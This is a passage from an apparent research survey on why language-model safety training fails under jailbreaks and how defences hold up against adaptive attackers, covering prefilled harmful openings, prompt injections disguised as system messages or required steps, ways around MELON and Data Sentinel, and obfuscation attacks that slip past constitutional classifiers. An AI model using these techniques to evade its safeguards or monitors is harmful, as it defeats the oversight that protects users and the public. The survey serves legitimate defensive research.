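The model lost little of its usefulness, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals. To counter this attack, the researchers proposed penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, which cut the attack's success rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. A company could apply this penalty when customers fine-tune through its website, but it would not stop somebody who has the weights and can choose their own training method.

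*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later tested much longer openings, giving models up to thousands of tokens of a harmful answer and checking whether they then refused. An opening of 25 tokens cut the refusal rate of several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, from almost 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted short openings better but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained with recovery examples still refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never did. Recovery training helped, but the protection faded as the harmful text grew longer, so the model had not learned to stop reliably at every length.

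Shallow alignment was still a problem in late 2026. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current alignment as shallow and proposes training a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The changes from this training extend across the whole assessment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to incomplete safety training at later token positions.

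### Watching an attack from the inside

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, used attribution graphs to trace one jailbreak. The prompt hid a dangerous word in the initial letters of other words and asked the model to work out the word and explain how to make what it named. According to the graph, separate features contributed the letters, and the model did not assemble the word internally before writing it. It therefore began to answer without having recognised the request as dangerous. After it wrote the word, features that favoured a grammatical continuation helped keep it answering until the end of the sentence, and it refused at the start of the next one.

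Several of the explanations apply to this case. The model's safety training did not cover the disguised request, as in mismatched generalisation, and the model's tendency to finish a sentence competed with its tendency to refuse. But the model recovered after a harmful start, so its refusal was not entirely shallow.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests that a model refused with versions of the same requests that jailbroke it, mainly using Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. Out of about 10,000 attacks, only 176 on Llama 3 8B and 378 on Llama 2 7B succeeded with a request that the model refused in its original form.

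The researchers traced the refusal direction back through the network to see which attention heads contributed to it. In Llama 3, 21 heads, mostly in the first few layers, contributed less under attack. Another 17, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more. The wording added by the attack caused most of this difference, since both groups of heads responded similarly to the original harmful words. An attack could thus suppress some of the signals that lead to refusal without hiding the harmful content from the rest of the network.

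To test whether the first group of heads mattered, Yin and colleagues suppressed it while giving the models plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. With eight heads suppressed, Llama 3 complied with 95% of the requests and Llama 2 with about 82%. With about 20 randomly chosen heads suppressed instead, they complied with only 4% and 10%, respectively. Losing the heads in the first group is therefore enough to prevent a refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that every successful attack works this way, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

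The signals that persisted were also weaker. Average activation in the middle layers was about 44% lower under attack than for plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3. Suppressing the second group of heads reduced it by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. The important finding is that these heads exist and help sustain a signal of harm after the model has stopped refusing. Their strength under attack is not a separate finding, because the researchers defined the group as heads whose contribution rises under attack.

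Zhang and colleagues found a similar signal later, while models were writing harmful answers. Partway through the reply, they inserted a marker that normally opens the model's turn, and they trained a linear probe on the activations there. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family they tested. The two kinds of reply were hard to tell apart at the very start and became easier to separate as they grew longer. The initial similarity may be why attacks that control the opening of the reply work so well.

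### Removing the circuit behind a jailbreak

If researchers can find the parts of a network that make a jailbreak work, switching them off should restore the refusal. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2025). They collected requests with optimised strings that made the model agree, then trained a mask to find the connections needed to reproduce the agreement. They kept 5% of the network's 1.6 million connections, so the resulting circuit still had about 80,000.

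They removed this circuit only while the model chose the first token of its reply, and let the intact model write the rest. Their summary says that this reduced attack success by up to 80%. The 80% is the refusal rate on the better of two sets of requests:

| How the first token was chosen | Refusals, general harmful requests | Refusals, hacking and theft |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 28% |
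| Without the circuit (found using one token of the answer) | 54% | 36% |
| Without the circuit (found using three tokens) | 80% | 48% |

A random token alone produced refusals about 30% of the time, so much of the effect came from disturbing the opening of the reply. Removing the circuit produced refusals more often, but the test used only 50 prompts. When the model wrote the whole reply without the circuit, the result was nonsense, and even its first tokens were nearly always the same. The researchers did not check how it handled ordinary requests. It might have refused those too, which would mean the circuit is not specific to jailbreaks.

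Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared attribution graphs for harmless prompts and jailbreak attempts in the same model. Of the four measures they tried, only the change in the strongest paths through the network was significantly correlated with jailbreak success ($r = 0.46$, $p = 0.010$). This is weak evidence, because only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded, and correcting for testing four measures raises the $p$-value to about 0.04. Switching off the three features they identified as most important did not stop any of the four successful attacks. They conclude that the vulnerability probably lies in distributed pathways, but they may have chosen the wrong features.

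Amplifying a few features can make a model's answers more harmful. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) started from harmful words in 265 prompts and found sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that were active on them. Amplifying up to three of these features together made some answers more harmful, most often when the features came from the last 12 of the model's 26 layers. The effect was much weaker when the prompts were rewritten to be harmless. These experiments identify features that can cause harmful answers, but an ordinary jailbreak may not rely on the same ones.

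### Do the findings hold for larger and newer models?

The evidence is strongest for the refusal direction and shallow alignment. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models of very different sizes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also extracted it from the newer Qwen3 8B, where adding and removing it had the expected effects. Zhang and colleagues found shallow refusals in several newer model families and in one commercial model.

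The more detailed accounts have much less support. Most of the studies that look at heads, circuits or features used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and several used Llama 2, released in 2023. Yin and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but too few attacks succeeded for them to treat it as more than supplementary evidence. Better-aligned models are harder to study this way because researchers need successful jailbreaks to compare with refusals.

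Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first tokens are no longer the start of the reply. Developers now train some of these models to reason about safety rules before answering. An attack may have to influence this reasoning before it can affect the answer. Outsiders can test this only on open models. A jailbreak of a commercial product may also have to get past separate classifiers, and studying the model alone would not explain how it got past them.

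### Could superposition make models vulnerable?

None of these studies explains why a small change to a prompt can have such a large effect on an internal signal. One proposed explanation is superposition. If features share space in the network, an attacker might be able to change one feature by activating unrelated ones.

Suppose a target feature with direction $t$ is absent, but ten unrelated features $f_i$ are active at full strength, and each overlaps with the target by 0.1. The network's reading of the target is

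$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} f_i \cdot t = 10 \times 0.1 = 1$$

which is the same as if the target were fully present. Ten features with overlaps of -0.1 could cancel a target that really is present, and this may be closer to what a jailbreak does to a refusal signal.

On ordinary text, this kind of interference mostly cancels out, because some overlaps are positive and others negative. For $n$ active features with typical overlap $\varepsilon$, the error is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who can choose features whose overlaps all have the same sign can raise the error to about $\varepsilon n$. In a space with as many dimensions as GPT-3's, 100 well-chosen features would shift a reading by about 0.9, ten times as much as 100 random ones. A network could therefore work well on average and still be easy to attack.

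The attack is harder than the idealised case suggests. If the ten features are at right angles, their sum has a length of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Transformers rescale activations before most steps, and scaling the sum to length 1 would reduce the reading to about 0.32. A threshold might then remove it. The attacker also has to find text that activates the right features without activating others that cancel their effect.

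In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition increased. In 2025, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found that controlling superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that training the models for robustness changed their superposition. They also found the second effect in ResNet18, an image classifier. The same year, Edward Stevinson and colleagues reported that they could predict attack patterns from how features were arranged in synthetic models and in a small image transformer.

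These experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but they don't show that it is the main cause, least of all in language models. Simple linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, although they have no hidden features to superpose. Many tiny changes to a linear classifier's input can add up in much the same way. If Cammarata is right that superposition is far less common than researchers had thought, it can explain fewer of the failures.

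Jailbreak studies have not settled the question either. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings to suppress one of their independent refusal directions, and these strings jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attacker can therefore use text to weaken a chosen internal signal, as the superposition account requires. But overlapping features may not be the reason, because the strings might have worked like the one Arditi and colleagues studied, which drew attention heads away from the harmful request.

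## Do defences survive an attacker who adapts to them?

Most published defences for language models withstand the attacks their designers tried but fail against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and works around it. Every defence depends on some assumption about what attackers will do, and an adaptive attacker looks for a way to violate that assumption.

### Prompts, training and filters

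The defence that takes the fewest resources is a protective prompt. Spotlighting, which targets prompt injection, marks outside material to help the model distinguish it from real instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material to keep the model on task. Both assume that an injection works by diverting the model from its task. RPO targets jailbreaks instead, and uses an automated search to find a prompt that blocks known attacks.

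A developer can also train the model on known attacks, but this relies on future attacks resembling them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Mistral 7B whose developers had trained it against optimised strings. Such strings worked on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but an attack in which another model rewords the request worked on 59.9%.

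Filters, the separate classifiers that check inputs or outputs, are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. Developers usually train small filters for prompt injection on harmless text and known attacks, so these filters rely on malicious instructions looking malicious.

### Disrupting harmful internal states

Zou and colleagues wanted a defence that did not depend on the form of the attack. Attacks vary, but they all succeed only if the model writes a harmful answer, and the model has to represent that answer internally to write it. Their method, circuit breakers, trains the model in a way that disrupts these representations.

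The researchers ran a model on harmful answers and trained it until its activations pointed at right angles to their original direction. On ordinary text, they trained it to keep its activations the same. The loss was

$$\text{loss} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big)_{\text{harmful}} + c_r\, \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the original model and the model in training. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ change over time, so that training starts with the harmful text and ends with equal weight on both terms. If the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations go off course and the answer tends to become incoherent.

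In the original tests, the method cut the success rate of harmful requests against Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer worked 3.3% of the time, down from 84.9%, so the method seemed to fix the problem of refusals that are only a few tokens deep. The model also refused more harmless requests, with the rate rising from 2.2% to 6.2% in one test. A more elaborate version called Cygnet completely resisted every attack except one that changes the input vectors directly.

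Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it trains the model to behave well while an adversary is tampering with them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternated between two steps. The adversary first looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations $h$ on the prompt that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

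$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\; -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid h + \delta)$$

The developer then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to refuse with $\delta^*$ still in place. This resembles Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, because the adversary doesn't have to find an input that would cause the bad behaviour. The method depends on the assumption that a small perturbation of this kind can imitate whatever a real attack does to the activations.

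Searching for strings during training took over 700 times as many passes through the network as this method. On Llama 3 8B, supplying the start of a harmful answer worked 48.8% of the time before training and 6.8% afterwards. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced the rate to 13.5%, so the tampering accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand.

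### Reasoning about the rules

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI has a model apply written safety rules to sample requests and write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge given the rules scores the answers.

This gives a model a chance to work out the real purpose of a disguised request. But it relies on the attacker being unable to steer the reasoning, and sometimes the attacker can, as with Chain-of-Thought Hijacking and the imitation reasoning that Ye and colleagues planted in a web page.

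### What happened to defences for image classifiers

A fixed list of old attacks is a poor test of any of these defences. The developer may have trained on the same or very similar attacks, and a real attacker will try something else if those all fail. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, where an attacker changes the pixels slightly to make the network mislabel a picture.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine supposedly resisted attackers with full access to the network, but the researchers broke six completely and one partly.

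The seven had a common fault. Attacks on images follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the error, and these defences made the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the network. Some added a processing step $g$ that changes the image very little but has no usable gradient. An attacker can deal with this by running the step normally and then calculating the gradient as if it were absent:

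$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many random draws.

The defence that held up best was a form of adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks as the model learns. Its accuracy under attack was 47% on a standard set of small images, far from secure but close to what its designers had reported.

After this, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to attack it adaptively themselves, but many did this poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences from major conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to tailor the attack to each defence.

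Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a weak test. One is that an attack fails even when it can change the input without limit, since an attacker who can change an image completely should always be able to change its label.

### How circuit breakers fared

A similar sign appeared in the original results for circuit breakers. The attack that changes input vectors directly is almost unrestricted, because the vectors don't have to match real tokens, yet it succeeded only 9.6% of the time against Llama 3 8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that this low rate reflected a weak attack rather than a strong defence. They raised the success rate to 51.7% by changing the optimisation method and the starting point, and to 100% by also sampling several answers during each attack.

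This attack requires access to a model's weights, and it also worked every time against three models without circuit breakers. It therefore shows that the first test was too weak, but provides little evidence about the risk to a commercial chatbot.

People with no access to the weights also got past defences. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers an ordinary chat window and 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. They jailbroke Cygnet on 70.4% of the requests. The earlier rate of zero came from automated attacks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the human test is closer to how a determined person would use a chatbot.

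The testers also attacked plain circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and a method that teaches a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, depending on the defence. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% needed more than one message. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers did, but the human testers found it easier to break. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can therefore overestimate every defence and rank them in the wrong order.

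### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It covered 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some attacks, score the results, keep the best and use them to write the next ones. They ran it in four ways:

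- **Gradients.** They used the search for optimised strings against RPO only, because they consider such searches unreliable on language models.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model had five tries per session, saw the target's replies and a score, and was itself trained on the results of many sessions.
- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attacks, for up to 800 queries per target.
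- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the target agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

The prompt-injection tests mostly used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Here the success rate is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working attack, even if most attempts failed.

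| Family | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% to 99% |
| Protective prompts | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | MELON | 95% |
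| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers as a defence that trains on known attacks, although Zou and colleagues designed them not to depend on particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not test latent adversarial training or Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic builds for its own models.

The successful attacks were often simple. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task, but this did not stop injected text that presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do that task. Attacks on StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which train models to ignore injected instructions, mostly imitated messages from the system. The filters missed instructions that looked like routine office procedure, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

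The secret checks depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, something in the material it read must have caused the action. The search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about this design. With that information, the attacking model wrote instructions that applied only if the agent was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

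Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats failure to do so as a sign of injection. The attackers found text that still let the model repeat the key but changed the main task, for example from judging a message's tone to judging whether the message was spam.

People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them took part and the search had only one run per scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

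### Is a broken defence still worth having?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and kept the defence's own benchmark where they could. The success rates therefore can't be used to rank the defences.

Their appendix does contain some evidence about cost. These are the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

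| Defence | Median queries to the first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 14 | 73% |
| MELON | 20 | 58% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 39% |

The medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate PIGuard's protection. Even so, the protective prompts barely hindered attackers, and the two filters that hindered attackers most also stopped the agent from doing nearly half of the work it could do before.

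Results from the contest are more favourable to MELON. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so MELON raises the number from about 9 to 250. But MELON made no such difference for GPT-5, and the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers that much, because people made different numbers of attempts at each challenge, which makes these rates noisy.

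Whether 250 attempts is enough depends on the attacker's situation. A company can suspend an account after 20 suspicious messages, but it can't do that to someone practising on their own copy of the system. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers and are useful as one part of a larger defence. They object to treating a few days of computing as a barrier comparable to encryption, and they are right when a single success is enough to cause the harm.

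The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, compared with 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini lowered its rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5 Mini held up better. OpenAI's training in reasoning about rules, or in ranking the developer's instructions above others, may have helped. The researchers expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

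They left out one promising group of defences, including CaMeL, in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. In most of their scenarios an injection could not have worked against such an agent, because nothing it read could change the plan. This comes closer than a protective prompt to the separation of commands from data that stops SQL injection. But many tasks can't be planned this way. An agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next needs some freedom to act on what it reads.

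### Defences tested in 2026

More researchers now test defences against attackers who adapt to them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences that look for jailbreaks in a model's activations, calls this kind of testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims and includes an adaptive test of its own proposed defence.

One simple defence, ordinary program code that checks each reply before the user sees it, has survived a long adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds and making more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6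 did so later. The program check let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

This is a good result for a narrow problem. A developer who hides three secrets knows exactly what must not appear in a reply, but nobody can list every harmful answer about weapons. Although one attacker failed 15,000 times, a different attacker might still get the model to disguise the secrets in a way the code doesn't recognise.

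### Can researchers measure progress at all?

Two groups argued in 2025 that research on attacks and defences was going badly for deeper reasons than weak tests. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues compared language models with image classifiers, which researchers had already spent a decade failing to secure. They presented the paper at a major conference in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

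Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from the usual definition of the problem. A model's weakness at an input $x$ is the largest change in its output that an attacker can cause:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x),\, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $C(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use and $d$ measures the change in the output. Any particular attack gives only a lower bound on $\delta^*$, since a better attack may exist. A weak attack gives a low bound, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

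For an image classifier, researchers could define every term. $C(x)$ might contain all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 8 steps out of 255, and $d$ records whether the label changed. For a chatbot, $C$ includes any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. The maximum is also harder to find. Gradient-based attacks reliably broke undefended image classifiers, but automated attacks on language models often fail even when they have no restrictions, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model is safe.

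Defences are also hard to evaluate because researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the same judge internally and block whatever it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge had missed harmful answers. An attack may fool both the judge and the target. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test on the same system.

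Both groups recommend working on smaller problems. Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether a paper is about protecting real systems or understanding why attacks work. A paper about real systems can reasonably demonstrate a harm that is hard to define, but one about understanding attacks should use a precise problem, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists and could measure how close each attack came to finding it, without a judge. Schwinn and colleagues also propose testing one simple kind of harm at a time, such as getting a model to use slurs, which software can detect easily. They want academics to focus on open models and shared leaderboards, and companies to keep fixed versions of their models available for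 research.

Schwinn and colleagues accept that there is a real danger that a defence could solve the small problem and still fail in use. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke many leading models, which a study of optimised strings would not have found. Language may also make some defences easier, because a filter can check the meaning of a chatbot's whole answer, whereas an image classifier gives it only a label to inspect.

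Rando and colleagues also consider the view that the field is progressing because each generation of models is harder to attack than the last. They reply that the improvement is mostly in average behaviour, and that most models still produce harmful answers under a strong attack. The results for GPT-5 Mini fit both views. It resisted more attacks than the other models but, with no added defence, still failed in three quarters of the scenarios.

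Schwinn and colleagues expected few outsiders to retest published defences, because attacking language models takes a lot of time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences later that year, but many of these researchers worked at the companies with the most time and computing power.

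## Does access to a model's internals make it easier to defend?

A developer who can read a model's activations can check every conversation for harm with almost no extra computation, but it is less clear that this makes the model harder to jailbreak. The best evidence on both points comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They started as text filters, and about a year later Anthropic added a linear probe that reads the model's activations.

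### Filters trained from a list of rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. They focused on these because a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. Such a person needs correct answers to many questions in a row and can't tell which answers are wrong.

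The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A model without safety training wrote both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

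Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this data as classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the main model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops.

They tested two versions of the system. The first was a prototype, which 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions, even when an answer counted with only half the detail of an unguarded model's. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but it had benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too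 strict to release.

The second version covered only chemical weapons and was much more practical. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the people who attacked the prototype never attacked this version, so their failure is little evidence that this version is robust.

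In a public demonstration in February 2025, participants attacked a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had got detailed answers to all eight questions. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a filter can be useful even if it lets some answers through. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a process has ten steps, each needs a detailed answer, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is

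$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because a method that works on one question then works on nearly all of them.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by finding two ways around the first version. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The output classifier receives only the disguised reply, which may look innocent without the prompt.

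Both kinds of attack tend to make the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the filter may get worse advice. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two lower scores worrying because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce the model's capability less.

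Their solution was an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt by itself, as before, and then checks the reply alongside that prompt. This makes a substitution easier to recognise because the prompt contains the instruction to use it. It also gives the classifier a second chance to catch a scattered request, since the model often reassembles the pieces in its reply.

The researchers then paid people to try to make both systems answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the system answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. People found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first-generation system, which Cunningham and colleagues had rebuilt for the comparison, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of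 the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier reads only text, so this improvement did not depend on access to the model's internals. The classifier also took about 50% more compute to run than the rebuilt first-generation system.

### Using the expensive classifier only when necessary

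To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues use a smaller classifier to check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads only to a second check.

If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

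$$c_1 + f c_2 = 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$$

In this system, sending all traffic to the stronger classifier would have cost about three times as much as sending it all to the small one, but the stronger classifier saw only about 10% of traffic. The two-stage design, newer underlying models and more efficient software together made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone.

People found five high-risk vulnerabilities in this version over 569,000 queries. No attack submitted for a reward got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

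In this design the first stage uses $1/1.3$, or about 77%, of the total compute. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little, so the researchers needed a first stage that used almost none.

### Reusing what the model has already computed

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation, even though the main model has already done so. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid this duplication by using a linear probe on the main model's activations. They found that the probe detected requests about biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Unlike circuit breakers, a probe doesn't change the main model's weights, so it can't make the model worse at other tasks.

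The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads the activations from every layer at token $t$, joined into one long vector $\psi_t$. It computes a score and converts it to a probability of harm:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

Training sets the probe's weights $W$ and constant $b$. The researchers estimate that such a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

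Judging each token separately would cause too many false alarms. A long reply gives the probe thousands of chances to produce a high score by accident, and one such score would be enough to block a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, of which 15 score -4 and one scores 12. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average score of -3 corresponds to about 5%. Harmful text should score highly over a longer stretch, so averaging lowers its score less. In tests, windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. Once the probe is in use, it instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

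Another problem comes from the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. To prevent this, the researchers multiply the error at each token by a weight that grows with its score:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

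A token with an average score of -4 then counts about 3,000 times less than one with a score of 4. The probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless without being penalised for what comes later, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attacks, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the stronger one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe and the stronger classifier made fairly different mistakes, so a weighted average of their scores worked better than either alone. The probe therefore seems to detect something that a separate model doesn't get from the text. However, the exchanges were a fixed set from people attacking other systems, and the researchers chose the best weights for the average using the same data.

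### The system that Anthropic put into production

The final system runs the probe on every exchange. About 5.5% go on to the stronger classifier, and the decision then depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$
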